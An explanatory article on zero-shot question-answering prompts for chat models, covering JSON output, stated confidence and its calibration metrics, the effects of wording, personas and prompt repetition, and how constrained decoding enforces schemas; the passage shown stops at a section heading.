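# Zero-shot prompts for question answering with chat models: wording, JSON output and self-reported confidence

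## The parts of a zero-shot prompt and the measures of stated confidence

A zero-shot prompt gives a language model a task and a question but no solved examples. It is the usual way to ask a chat model a question. Developers who build software on such models often also ask for the reply as JSON, a text format of named fields that a program can read, and for a number for how likely the answer is to be correct. Papers call this number verbalized confidence, or more plainly, stated confidence. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list some ways a program can act on it: decline to answer, check the answer against an outside source, pass the question to a stronger model, or hand the case to a human expert. Each of these goes wrong if the number has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

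A complete prompt of this kind might read:

> Answer the following question.
>
> Question: Which chemical element did Marie and Pierre Curie discover first?
>
> Reply with one JSON object and nothing else. Give it these fields, in this order:
>
> "reasoning": a short explanation of how you reach the answer
>
> "answer": the answer alone, as short as possible
>
> "confidence": an integer from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be correct (0 = no confidence at all, 100 = absolute certainty)

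A good reply would have a sentence about the Curies' work in 1898 in the first field, "polonium" in the second and perhaps 95 in the third. An easy mistake would be to answer "radium", which the Curies announced some months later.

The first line sets the task, the second gives the question, and the rest specifies the form of the reply. The prompt asks for a single JSON object with nothing around it so that software can find the answer without searching through prose. A short answer is easier for a script to compare with an answer key. The "reasoning" field lets the model write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain of thought.

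The labels in the confidence line come from the template in Dai and Wang's *Beyond 0–100* (2026), a study of how the choice of scale changes the numbers that models report. Dai and Wang argue that without labels at both ends, a model given a scale from 20 to 100 might treat 20 as moderate confidence when it is the minimum. The word "integer" prevents replies that a program cannot parse. When they omitted it in pilot runs, about 8% of responses contained a non-integer or a range such as "85–90". To compare scales of different lengths, they convert a report c on a scale from l to u into (c − l)/(u − l), so that 95 on the 0–100 scale becomes 0.95. The labels only loosely support reading the result as a probability, since "no confidence at all" is not quite the same as "certainly wrong". The prompt above therefore includes the words "how likely the answer is to be correct".

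The prompt alone can't force the model to follow its instructions. Some providers can enforce the format with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break it.

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question, each with its finished JSON reply. The examples show what a zero-shot prompt has to spell out, such as the length of the answer and the output format. In one experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) put ten solved trivia questions before each new one simply so that the models would almost always answer in the right format. A list of blank fields to fill in does not make a prompt few-shot, because it contains no solved question.

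### How the prompt reaches the model

A chat model reads instructions and questions alike as part of one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), which it then continues. A chat template converts the conversation into this sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing directions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's. The template joins them into one text, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. The prompt above would normally be a single user message, though a developer with many questions might put the format rules in the system message and only the question in the user message. Most templates add a marker at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

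Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. A developer can also write the start of the assistant's turn, such as the opening brace and the name of the first field, and let the model continue from there. Hugging Face recommends this "prefilling" for control over the format. In reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before their visible reply, prefilling the visible reply closes the reasoning block before the model has generated anything in it.

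Commercial API providers apply the template where users can't see it, and they order the pieces differently, so the same request can reach two models as different texts. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models collects system and developer messages from anywhere in the conversation and joins them into one system message. OpenAI changed its Responses API with GPT-6.2 so that top-level instructions now come after the input.

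Order matters because a model generates text from left to right. Each new token depends on everything before it, the prompt and the model's own output alike, and on nothing after it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write a response as a reasoning trace r, an answer a and a confidence c. For a prompt x, the probability of the whole response is then a product:

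P(r, a, c | x) = P(r | x) · P(a | x, r) · P(c | x, r, a)

The order of the JSON fields determines which terms appear in this product. With "reasoning" first, the explanation can change the answer. If "answer" came first, the model would choose "polonium" or "radium" before writing the explanation, which could then no longer affect the choice. If "confidence" came first, the model would be predicting its confidence in an answer it had not yet written. In the prompt above, "confidence" comes last, so it can depend on the answer and on any doubts in the reasoning. Field order may matter less for a reasoning model, which works through the question before it writes the JSON.

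### Three sources of confidence

The model generates its stated confidence as text, by the same process that produces an answer such as "polonium". Nothing in that process guarantees that answers given with a confidence of 95 are right 95% of the time. Wang and Zhang see this as the method's main weakness, because the number may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

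Confidence can also come from the token probabilities. Before it writes each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software with access to these values can look up the ones that belong to the answer. Many answers span several tokens, and a plain product would penalize the longer ones. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore take the geometric mean over the n tokens of the answer:

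token confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose "polonium" splits into two tokens with probabilities 0.80 and 0.98. The score is the square root of their product, 0.784, or about 0.89. These probabilities depend on the preceding text, so the same answer gets a different score under a different prompt. Another difficulty is that the probability applies to a string of words rather than a claim, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. If a model is equally likely to write "polonium", "Po" or "element 84", its probability is split among three strings, so each gets a low probability even if the model always names the same element. One way around this is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of the token for "true", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True).

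Agreement among repeated samples is a measure of confidence that doesn't require probabilities. The user sends the same prompt several times with random sampling, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and takes the share of the largest group. For example, seven replies of "polonium" and three of "radium" give a confidence of 0.7. This share estimates how often the model would reach that answer across all the wordings and lines of reasoning it might produce. It measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.0.

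Anyone who can send a prompt can ask for a number or collect repeated samples, but only some providers return token probabilities, and published accounts conflict on which ones do. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing models, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return them. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, list OpenAI among those that do not, along with Claude and Amazon's Bedrock. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, also give GPT as an example of a model that does not. These papers probably refer to different models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese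 edition of its compatibility page, lists the field for these values as always empty for Claude. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every probability, but users of the leading commercial models cannot count on getting any.

That leaves most users with the stated number and with agreement, and the choice between them depends a good deal on how many calls and tokens each needs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the stated number at one call to the model and agreement at k calls for k samples. Merdjanovska and colleagues counted tokens on four text-classification datasets, with a bare class label as the baseline. A label with a stated confidence used 1.7 times as many tokens, and four samples used 4 times as many. The absolute gap widens when every sample includes a page of reasoning. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual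 LLMs* (2026) also gives expense as the barrier to repeated sampling. Hayes and colleagues instead train a separate model to judge whether a response is correct, which needs one pass through that model and no access to the original one.

The practice of asking a model to state its confidence as a number goes back to three papers. In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to write its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem, which they called "verbalized probability". They used GPT-3's measured accuracy on each type of problem as the training label, so the model learned to write low numbers for the types it usually got wrong. Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied P(True) and a related quantity, P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question before it has proposed one. They tried training models to write P(IK) as a percentage, but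 saw no major gains in early experiments and used an extra output layer instead. They worked mainly with base models, which predict text and have had no chat training. Zero-shot P(True) was poorly calibrated in these models and typically close to 50%, but adding solved examples to the prompt improved it. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used neither training nor examples. They asked chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, and found that the stated probabilities were typically better calibrated than those estimated from repeated samples. Kim and Kang were still using their prompt in 2026.

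### Calibration, ranking and a worked example

A user can want two different things from a confidence score. One is that the number be true at face value: among answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. This is calibration. The other is that right answers receive higher numbers than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are, so that a person with time to check ten answers out of a hundred can start with the ten lowest. Wang and Zhang call this ranking or discrimination. To put both into formulas, let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, between 0 and 1, and let zᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value q that occurs,

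Pr(z = 1 | c = q) = q

Real data never satisfy this exactly, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. It sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence. For each bin b, with n_b answers in it, it takes the distance between the share of correct answers, acc(b), and the average confidence, conf(b), and then averages these distances with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

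The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. A score of 0.25 on the Brier scale is what a constant 0.5 earns, regardless of how many answers are right. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking alone. Take one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences c⁺ and c⁻:

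AUROC = Pr(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ · Pr(c⁺ = c⁻)

A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose that a model receives the prompt above with ten questions. It gives a confidence of 95 for eight answers, of which six are correct, and 60 for the other two, of which one is correct. Accuracy in the first group is 0.75, which is 0.20 below the stated confidence of 0.95. Accuracy in the second group is 0.50, which is 0.10 below the stated 0.60. ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. For the Brier score, the six correct answers at 0.95 contribute 0.0025 each and the two wrong ones 0.9025 each, while the correct answer at 0.60 contributes 0.16 and the wrong one 0.36. These add up to 2.34, almost four fifths of which comes from the two wrong answers at 0.95, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.234.

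AUROC compares each of the seven correct answers with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in six pairs and the lower confidence in two. The remaining 13 are ties and count half, so the AUROC is (6 + 6.5)/21, or about 0.60. The value is so low mainly because the answers have only two distinct confidence values, which makes most pairs ties.

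A model that wrote 70 every time would have done better on two of the three measures. Seven of the ten answers are correct, so a constant 0.70 matches the accuracy and ECE falls to zero. The Brier score improves to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. But AUROC drops to 0.5, and the number is useless for deciding which answers to check.

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
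| 0.95 for eight, 0.60 for two | 0.18 | 0.234 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 for all ten | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 for eight, 0.50 for two | 0 | 0.200 | 0.60 |

Wang, Luo and colleagues warn of this loophole in general terms, and Tian and colleagues note that a system which guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE. The last row of the table replaces each stated number with the accuracy of its group, as a developer could do after grading a sample of answers. Calibration becomes perfect, but AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers has not changed. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the stated numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. Miscalibration accounts for 0.034 of the original 0.234, and the remaining 0.200 reflects how poorly the two groups separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable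 single summary, but the constant 0.70 still gets a better Brier score than the numbers the model stated.

Published values of ECE also depend on how the researchers drew their bins. Dai and Wang use ten bins of equal width by default, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. The choice has a large effect when most answers have one of only two or three confidence values. Dai and Wang computed ECE both ways for the same GPT-5.2 answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and got 0.082 with equal widths and 0.051 with equal numbers. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the two values were 0.115 and 0.078.

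Grading methods also vary, and the choice affects all three measures. Tian and colleagues found that exact matching against a single reference answer would reject too many correct replies, so they had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether two answers meant the same thing. Kim and Kang accept an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. A strict grader that marks "Po" wrong when the reference answer is "polonium" lowers measured accuracy, which makes a model with high stated confidence look more overconfident than it is.

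## Experiments on instructions, roles and wording

The example prompt opens with a plain instruction, "Answer the following question". Developers often add to it by asking the model to think step by step, telling it that it is an expert, promising it money or saying please. Researchers test whether such additions help by asking the same model the same questions with different wordings and comparing accuracy.

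### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

The best-known addition is "Let's think step by step", which *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used in a procedure with two calls to the model. The first prompt was the question followed by "A: Let's think step by step", and the model continued with its reasoning. The second call made up for the lack of solved examples. Its prompt contained the question, that reasoning and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed. A script then took the first number in the reply.

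Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Prompts with eight solved examples that included written reasoning scored higher, at 93.0% and 48.7%. The added sentence made little difference on two sets of easier arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

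Some of these comparisons depended heavily on the closing phrase. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without step-by-step reasoning when the closing phrase specified the answer format, and 54.3% when it was "The answer is". Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the script probably failed to find a yes or no in most of the replies to the first phrase. Step-by-step reasoning appeared to add 42 points with the first phrase, but lowered the score by 2 points with the second.

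Later work supports the pattern of large gains in arithmetic and small ones elsewhere. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found strong benefits mainly in math and logic. *QuantumBench* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of problems in quantum science, tested the instruction on ten non-reasoning models. Many improved, but generally not by much.

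One reason for small gains is that newer models write out their reasoning anyway. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes this to training data full of worked solutions, and suggests that an explicit instruction may conflict with the way a model would otherwise reason. To measure the effect of this unprompted reasoning, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 open-weight models the same questions under three conditions. The first asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the second asked for the final answer alone. The third forced a direct answer by prefilling the start of the answer and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens.

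When the prompt asked for the answer alone, 43% of the models' replies still ran past 16 tokens, both on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. About two thirds of these long replies contained at least one real step of reasoning. On MATH-500, the long replies were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for step-by-step answers to the same questions. Even with the instruction "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of the replies on GSM8K were long.

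A comparison between "think step by step" and "give only the final answer" is therefore partly a comparison of reasoning with reasoning. Ariel and colleagues assume that long replies score like step-by-step answers and short ones like forced answers. If w is the share of long replies, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) · gain over forced answers

For example, the most accurate model tested, the commercial Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, wrote long replies to 79% of the requests for a bare answer on MATH-500. Step-by-step prompting gained 16.0 points over forced answers, so the formula predicts a gain of about 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points over requested ones. The measured gain was 2.7 points. The formula did not help on HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Long replies there were often just long names, and step-by-step prompting added little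 in any case (the median gain was 0.7 points).

For the same reason, the instruction should add little to a reasoning model. It works by making the model generate useful steps before the answer, and a reasoning model does that whether or not the prompt asks for it. Ariel and colleagues did not test the instruction on models with their reasoning mode on, but they note that this mode can no longer be turned off in the current flagship models of three leading developers. The instruction still matters for a model that would otherwise answer at once, but it makes the reply longer. For one prealgebra question, the same model wrote 12 tokens when forced to answer directly, 84 when asked for the answer alone and 218 when asked to think step by step. A JSON reply with only an "answer" field would be close to the forced condition.

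### Roles, tips and politeness

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as an expert in the subject of the question. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert personas of three lengths on six models. Accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended replies out of ten, personas raised scores in five of eight categories, by as much as 0.65 for extracting information from a text, but lowered the coding score by the same amount. The gains came mostly in categories where format and tone count toward the grade.

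Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a persona pushes the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. In one example, they asked Mistral-7B for the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a mathematician's persona it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one. In the models distilled from a reasoning model, however, almost any persona, relevant or not, raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, so the added text probably mattered more than the expertise it described. Several models in this study are small and old by current standards, and the loss on MMLU may be smaller in stronger ones.

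Descriptions of the person asking can also affect accuracy. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports tests of six models on five question-answering datasets, using prompts with user descriptions that either fit the topic or did not. Descriptions that did not fit typically lowered accuracy. In the worst case, a model lost 55% of its original accuracy on biomedical research questions. Descriptions that fit the topic raised accuracy for almost every model on the same dataset. A developer who puts a user's profile into every prompt could therefore lower accuracy without noticing.

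Promises of money seem to have no effect on accuracy. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts, for a total of 3,680 answers per prompt. Average accuracy was 68.5% with a neutral prompt, 68.6% with a promised bonus of $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% with a statement that there would be no payment. Telling the model that it was a human participant in an experiment made no difference either. With this many answers, the experiment would probably have detected an average effect of three percentage points. The paper's regression tables contain several p-values above 1, which is impossible, so the plain averages are better evidence.

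Belotti and colleagues found that the promise of a bonus did not improve accuracy under the settings they tested. A model can spend more computation on a question by writing more tokens before it answers, and the experiments of Ariel and colleagues show that wording affects how often it does so. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they explain their result by arguing that a model has no effort to adjust because each query triggers a fixed computation. A bonus might in principle have lengthened the reasoning, but they had already set reasoning effort to "high" where they could and capped each reply at 2,048 tokens.

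The effect of politeness is less clear. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times under each wording. The report counted the questions that each model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90 and in at least 51. The wordings differed significantly in only one of these six comparisons. With "please", GPT-4o-mini got 6.6 percentage points more of the questions right in at least 51 runs. GPT-4o's difference at that threshold was in the opposite direction and not significant.

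On some individual questions, however, the choice of phrase made a large difference. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one phrase, and another question 63 points more often with the other. Meincke and colleagues picked out the largest differences without correcting for that selection, but with 100 runs per phrase, gaps of this size are very unlikely to be chance. They don't establish that politeness was the cause, because an equally polite rewording might have changed accuracy on the same questions just as much.

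A small invented example shows how such changes can vanish from an average. Suppose that a developer asks four questions 100 times with each phrase and counts the correct answers:

| Question | "Please" | "I order you" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | −60 |
| 2 | 25 | 85 | +60 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 0 |

Both phrases average 65%, and each gets two of the four questions right in most runs. But on question 1, the first phrase gets a correct answer nine times in ten and the second only three times in ten. This difference is hard to exploit, because finding the better phrase for a question requires grading many replies to it, and anyone who can do that already knows the answer. Asking with both phrases and comparing the replies would at least show that the answers to questions 1 and 2 are unstable.

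The choice of standard also matters for other parts of the prompt. When Meincke and colleagues removed the line telling the model how to format its answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell by 12.1. Under the 51-run standard, each model's share changed by only 1.5 points, in opposite directions. The line seems to have made correct answers more consistent without increasing the number of questions that the models usually got right.

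### Spacing, punctuation and answer matching

The layout of a prompt can affect accuracy even when its meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the spaces, separators, capital letters and option numbering in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points for LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. The largest difference for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. In one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

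A layout that suited one model was often poor for another, which made comparisons between models unreliable. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, the trailing model led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to layout, with a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 layouts. However, all of these prompts contained at least one solved example, and the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are a weak guide to zero-shot prompts for current chat models.

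Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the grading. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and on five of the benchmarks they scored the results in two ways. One was the usual automatic method, which either searches the reply for an answer in a fixed form or compares the probabilities of the answer options. The other was a language model that judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the automatic method put Gemma-2's accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge. Twelve scores that far apart cannot have such a small standard deviation, so this may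 be a misprint for 1.7.)

On the MATH benchmark, where the automatic method could recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, it was about as stable as the judge. This supports the argument, because a better matching rule removed the problem without any change to the models.

The data from Sclar and colleagues allow a partial check, because they too scored replies in two ways. Prefix matching requires the reply to begin with the expected answer. Probability ranking selects the valid option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so there is no reply to misread. A single small change, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases under prefix matching and in 11% under probability ranking. Strict matching could therefore account for about half of these larger swings, but not the rest. Hua and colleagues distrust probability ranking as well,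 because a chat model may express the right answer in words that are not among the options, so these figures alone cannot settle the dispute.

The argument in *Flaw or Artifact?* is convincing for averages and rankings of models, but much less so for a single hard question, as Hua and colleagues' own data show. Human annotators graded Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Gemma-2 answered the other 24 GPQA questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Rigid matching cannot be the cause, because people did the grading, and neither can random sampling, because the model always took the most likely next token. Average accuracy hardly moved because the changes largely canceled out, as they do in the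 table above.

The 2026 experiments by Ariel and colleagues support both parts of this conclusion. When they ranked models by their gain from step-by-step prompting, 92–96% of model pairs were in the same order under two random templates. Strict matching was still risky. One Qwen model with 125 billion parameters left out the required box around the answer in 31,129 of its 38,251 direct replies on GSM8K, and a strict grader would have rejected those replies even if the answers were correct.

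But rewording the request for a final answer did affect accuracy when it changed how often the models reasoned. On GSM8K, the share of long replies varied by at least 20 percentage points across four wordings in 13 models, and accuracy rose with that share in all 13. Forced answers, which left no room for reasoning, stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% correct on average under every wording tried. Developers who reword a prompt should therefore check reply length as well as accuracy.

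### Repeating the prompt

Another way to change a prompt without changing its meaning is to send it twice in a row. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines. Fourteen of the tests used tasks that the researchers had designed to show the benefit. In one of these, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. The other 56 tests used standard benchmarks, and repetition significantly improved accuracy in at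 least 33 of them, even if it did so in all 14 of the designed tests.

Repeating the prompt works around a limit of left-to-right processing. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question. In the second copy, every token can draw on the whole first copy, including the question. As this explanation predicts, repetition helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came first. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the extra length alone does not explain the improvement.

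Repetition added almost nothing when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because written reasoning often begins by restating the question. Repetition is easy to try with a model that answers directly. It does not lengthen the reply, and it slowed responses only for some very long prompts to Claude models, but a provider that charges for input tokens will charge for both copies.

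Repeating only the question is less promising. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that it neither improved nor harmed performance on HotPotQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. The two results may be compatible, because when a passage comes before the question, repeating only the question still leaves the model with one copy of the passage, which it processed before it reached the question.

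## How JSON output is enforced, and the dispute over the first test of its cost

The example prompt ends by asking for one JSON object with the fields "reasoning", "answer" and "confidence". Even a small departure from this format can break the program that reads the output, such as an extra sentence before the opening brace or "95%" where the program expects a number. Developers can prevent this in several ways, which differ in what they guarantee.

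Asking for JSON in the prompt can be used with any model but doesn't guarantee that the output will follow the requested format. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated formats got 93% of them right on a test without any enforcement, while an older GPT-4 model got less than 40%.

JSON mode is a request setting that makes the output valid JSON but doesn't enforce particular fields. The prompt must still ask for JSON. OpenAI warns that without this instruction the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit, and its API rejects requests that don't contain the word "JSON".

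To control the fields as well, a developer can send a JSON Schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and value types that the output must contain. For the running example it could be:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning":  {"type": "string"},
    "answer":     {"type": "string"},
    "confidence": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100}
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer", "confidence"],
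  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The provider then enforces the schema with constrained decoding. OpenAI introduced this in August 2024. Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025).

Function calling is another way to get JSON output. The developer describes a function and its parameters, and the model replies with the arguments for a call in JSON. Function calling is mainly used to connect models to tools such as databases, but a developer can also define a dummy function with the parameters "reasoning", "answer" and "confidence" and force the model to call it. The arguments are certain to match the description only if the provider offers a strict setting and the developer turns it on.

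Finally, a developer can let the model answer in free text, then make a second call to convert the reply to JSON. This keeps the format from affecting the reasoning, but the extra call costs money and takes time, and the conversion can introduce errors.

### Masking one token at a time

To enforce a schema, OpenAI's software first converts it into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. After each token, it works out which tokens could come next under those rules and sets the probability of all others to zero. If p is the model's own distribution and A is the set of allowed tokens at step t, the model samples from

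q(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) / Σ_{v ∈ A} p(v | x₍<ₜ₎) if xₜ is in A, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the model has written everything up to the colon after "confidence". It might continue with 95 (probability 0.60), with 0 as the start of 0.95 (0.30), or with a quotation mark as the start of "high" (0.10). The schema requires an integer, so the mask removes the quotation mark. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.67 for 95 and 0.33 for 0.

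After 95, the model might assign probability 0.90 to the closing brace and 0.10 to a percent sign. The mask removes the percent sign, so the output ends with a confidence of 95. After 0, the model might assign 0.98 to a decimal point and 0.02 to the closing brace. The integer grammar does not allow a decimal point, and JSON does not allow more digits after a leading zero, so only the brace is left. The program then receives a valid confidence of 0, although the model would otherwise have written 0.95.

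| Value | Model's own probability of writing it | Share of the model's valid outputs | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.540 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

A user who sampled without a mask and discarded every invalid reply would see a 0 in about one of every hundred valid replies. With the mask, a third of replies would be 0. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because the mask checks only whether a token can still lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one from there. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with 17 valid strings to which the model assigns equal probability. Masking produces one of them half the time because it is the only valid string that starts with 0.

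They also derive the ideal correction, which multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to complete a valid output:

q*(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) ∝ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) · P(valid output | x₍<ₜ₎, xₜ)

In the confidence example, this chance is 0.90 after 95 and 0.02 after 0, which restores the shares of 0.99 and 0.01. Realistic outputs have far too many possible continuations to compute the chance exactly. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed estimating it from repeated samples, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), their method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to predict the correction. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, the better versions cut the divergence from the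 ideal distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, and took at most 1.25 times as long. Their evaluation of divergence and speed doesn't show how much the correction would help with question answering.

A simpler remedy is a clear prompt. A model told to write an integer from 0 to 100 will rarely start on "0.95", so the mask distorts little. This is a good reason to describe the format in the prompt even when the provider enforces it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) excluded enforcement without such a description from their experiments because the output was incoherent. The advice may not suit every provider, though. *JSON response*, a copy of a guide to Google's software library, advises against repeating the schema in the prompt because this can lower quality.

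### What a schema can and cannot guarantee

An enforced schema can fix the names of the fields, their types and, to some extent, their permitted values. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises valid JSON with the right types and all required fields. OpenAI also accepts the numeric limits in the schema above, "minimum" and "maximum", but Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists numerical constraints as unsupported. A schema for Claude can therefore require an integer but can't keep it between 0 and 100, so the program has to check the range.

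These guarantees do not hold if the model refuses the request or reaches the token limit before it closes the JSON object. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that masking controls what the decoder can emit but does not ensure that generation ends or that the content is correct.

A schema cannot ensure that an answer is true. The schema above accepts either "radium" or "polonium" with a confidence of 95, and it would accept any other integer in the range, however often the model is wrong. Enforcement can also hide problems, such as a question that rests on a false premise. A model might point this out in prose, but the schema still requires an answer and a number. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input does not fit the schema, and recommends that the prompt specify what to return in such cases.

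### Whether the fields keep their order

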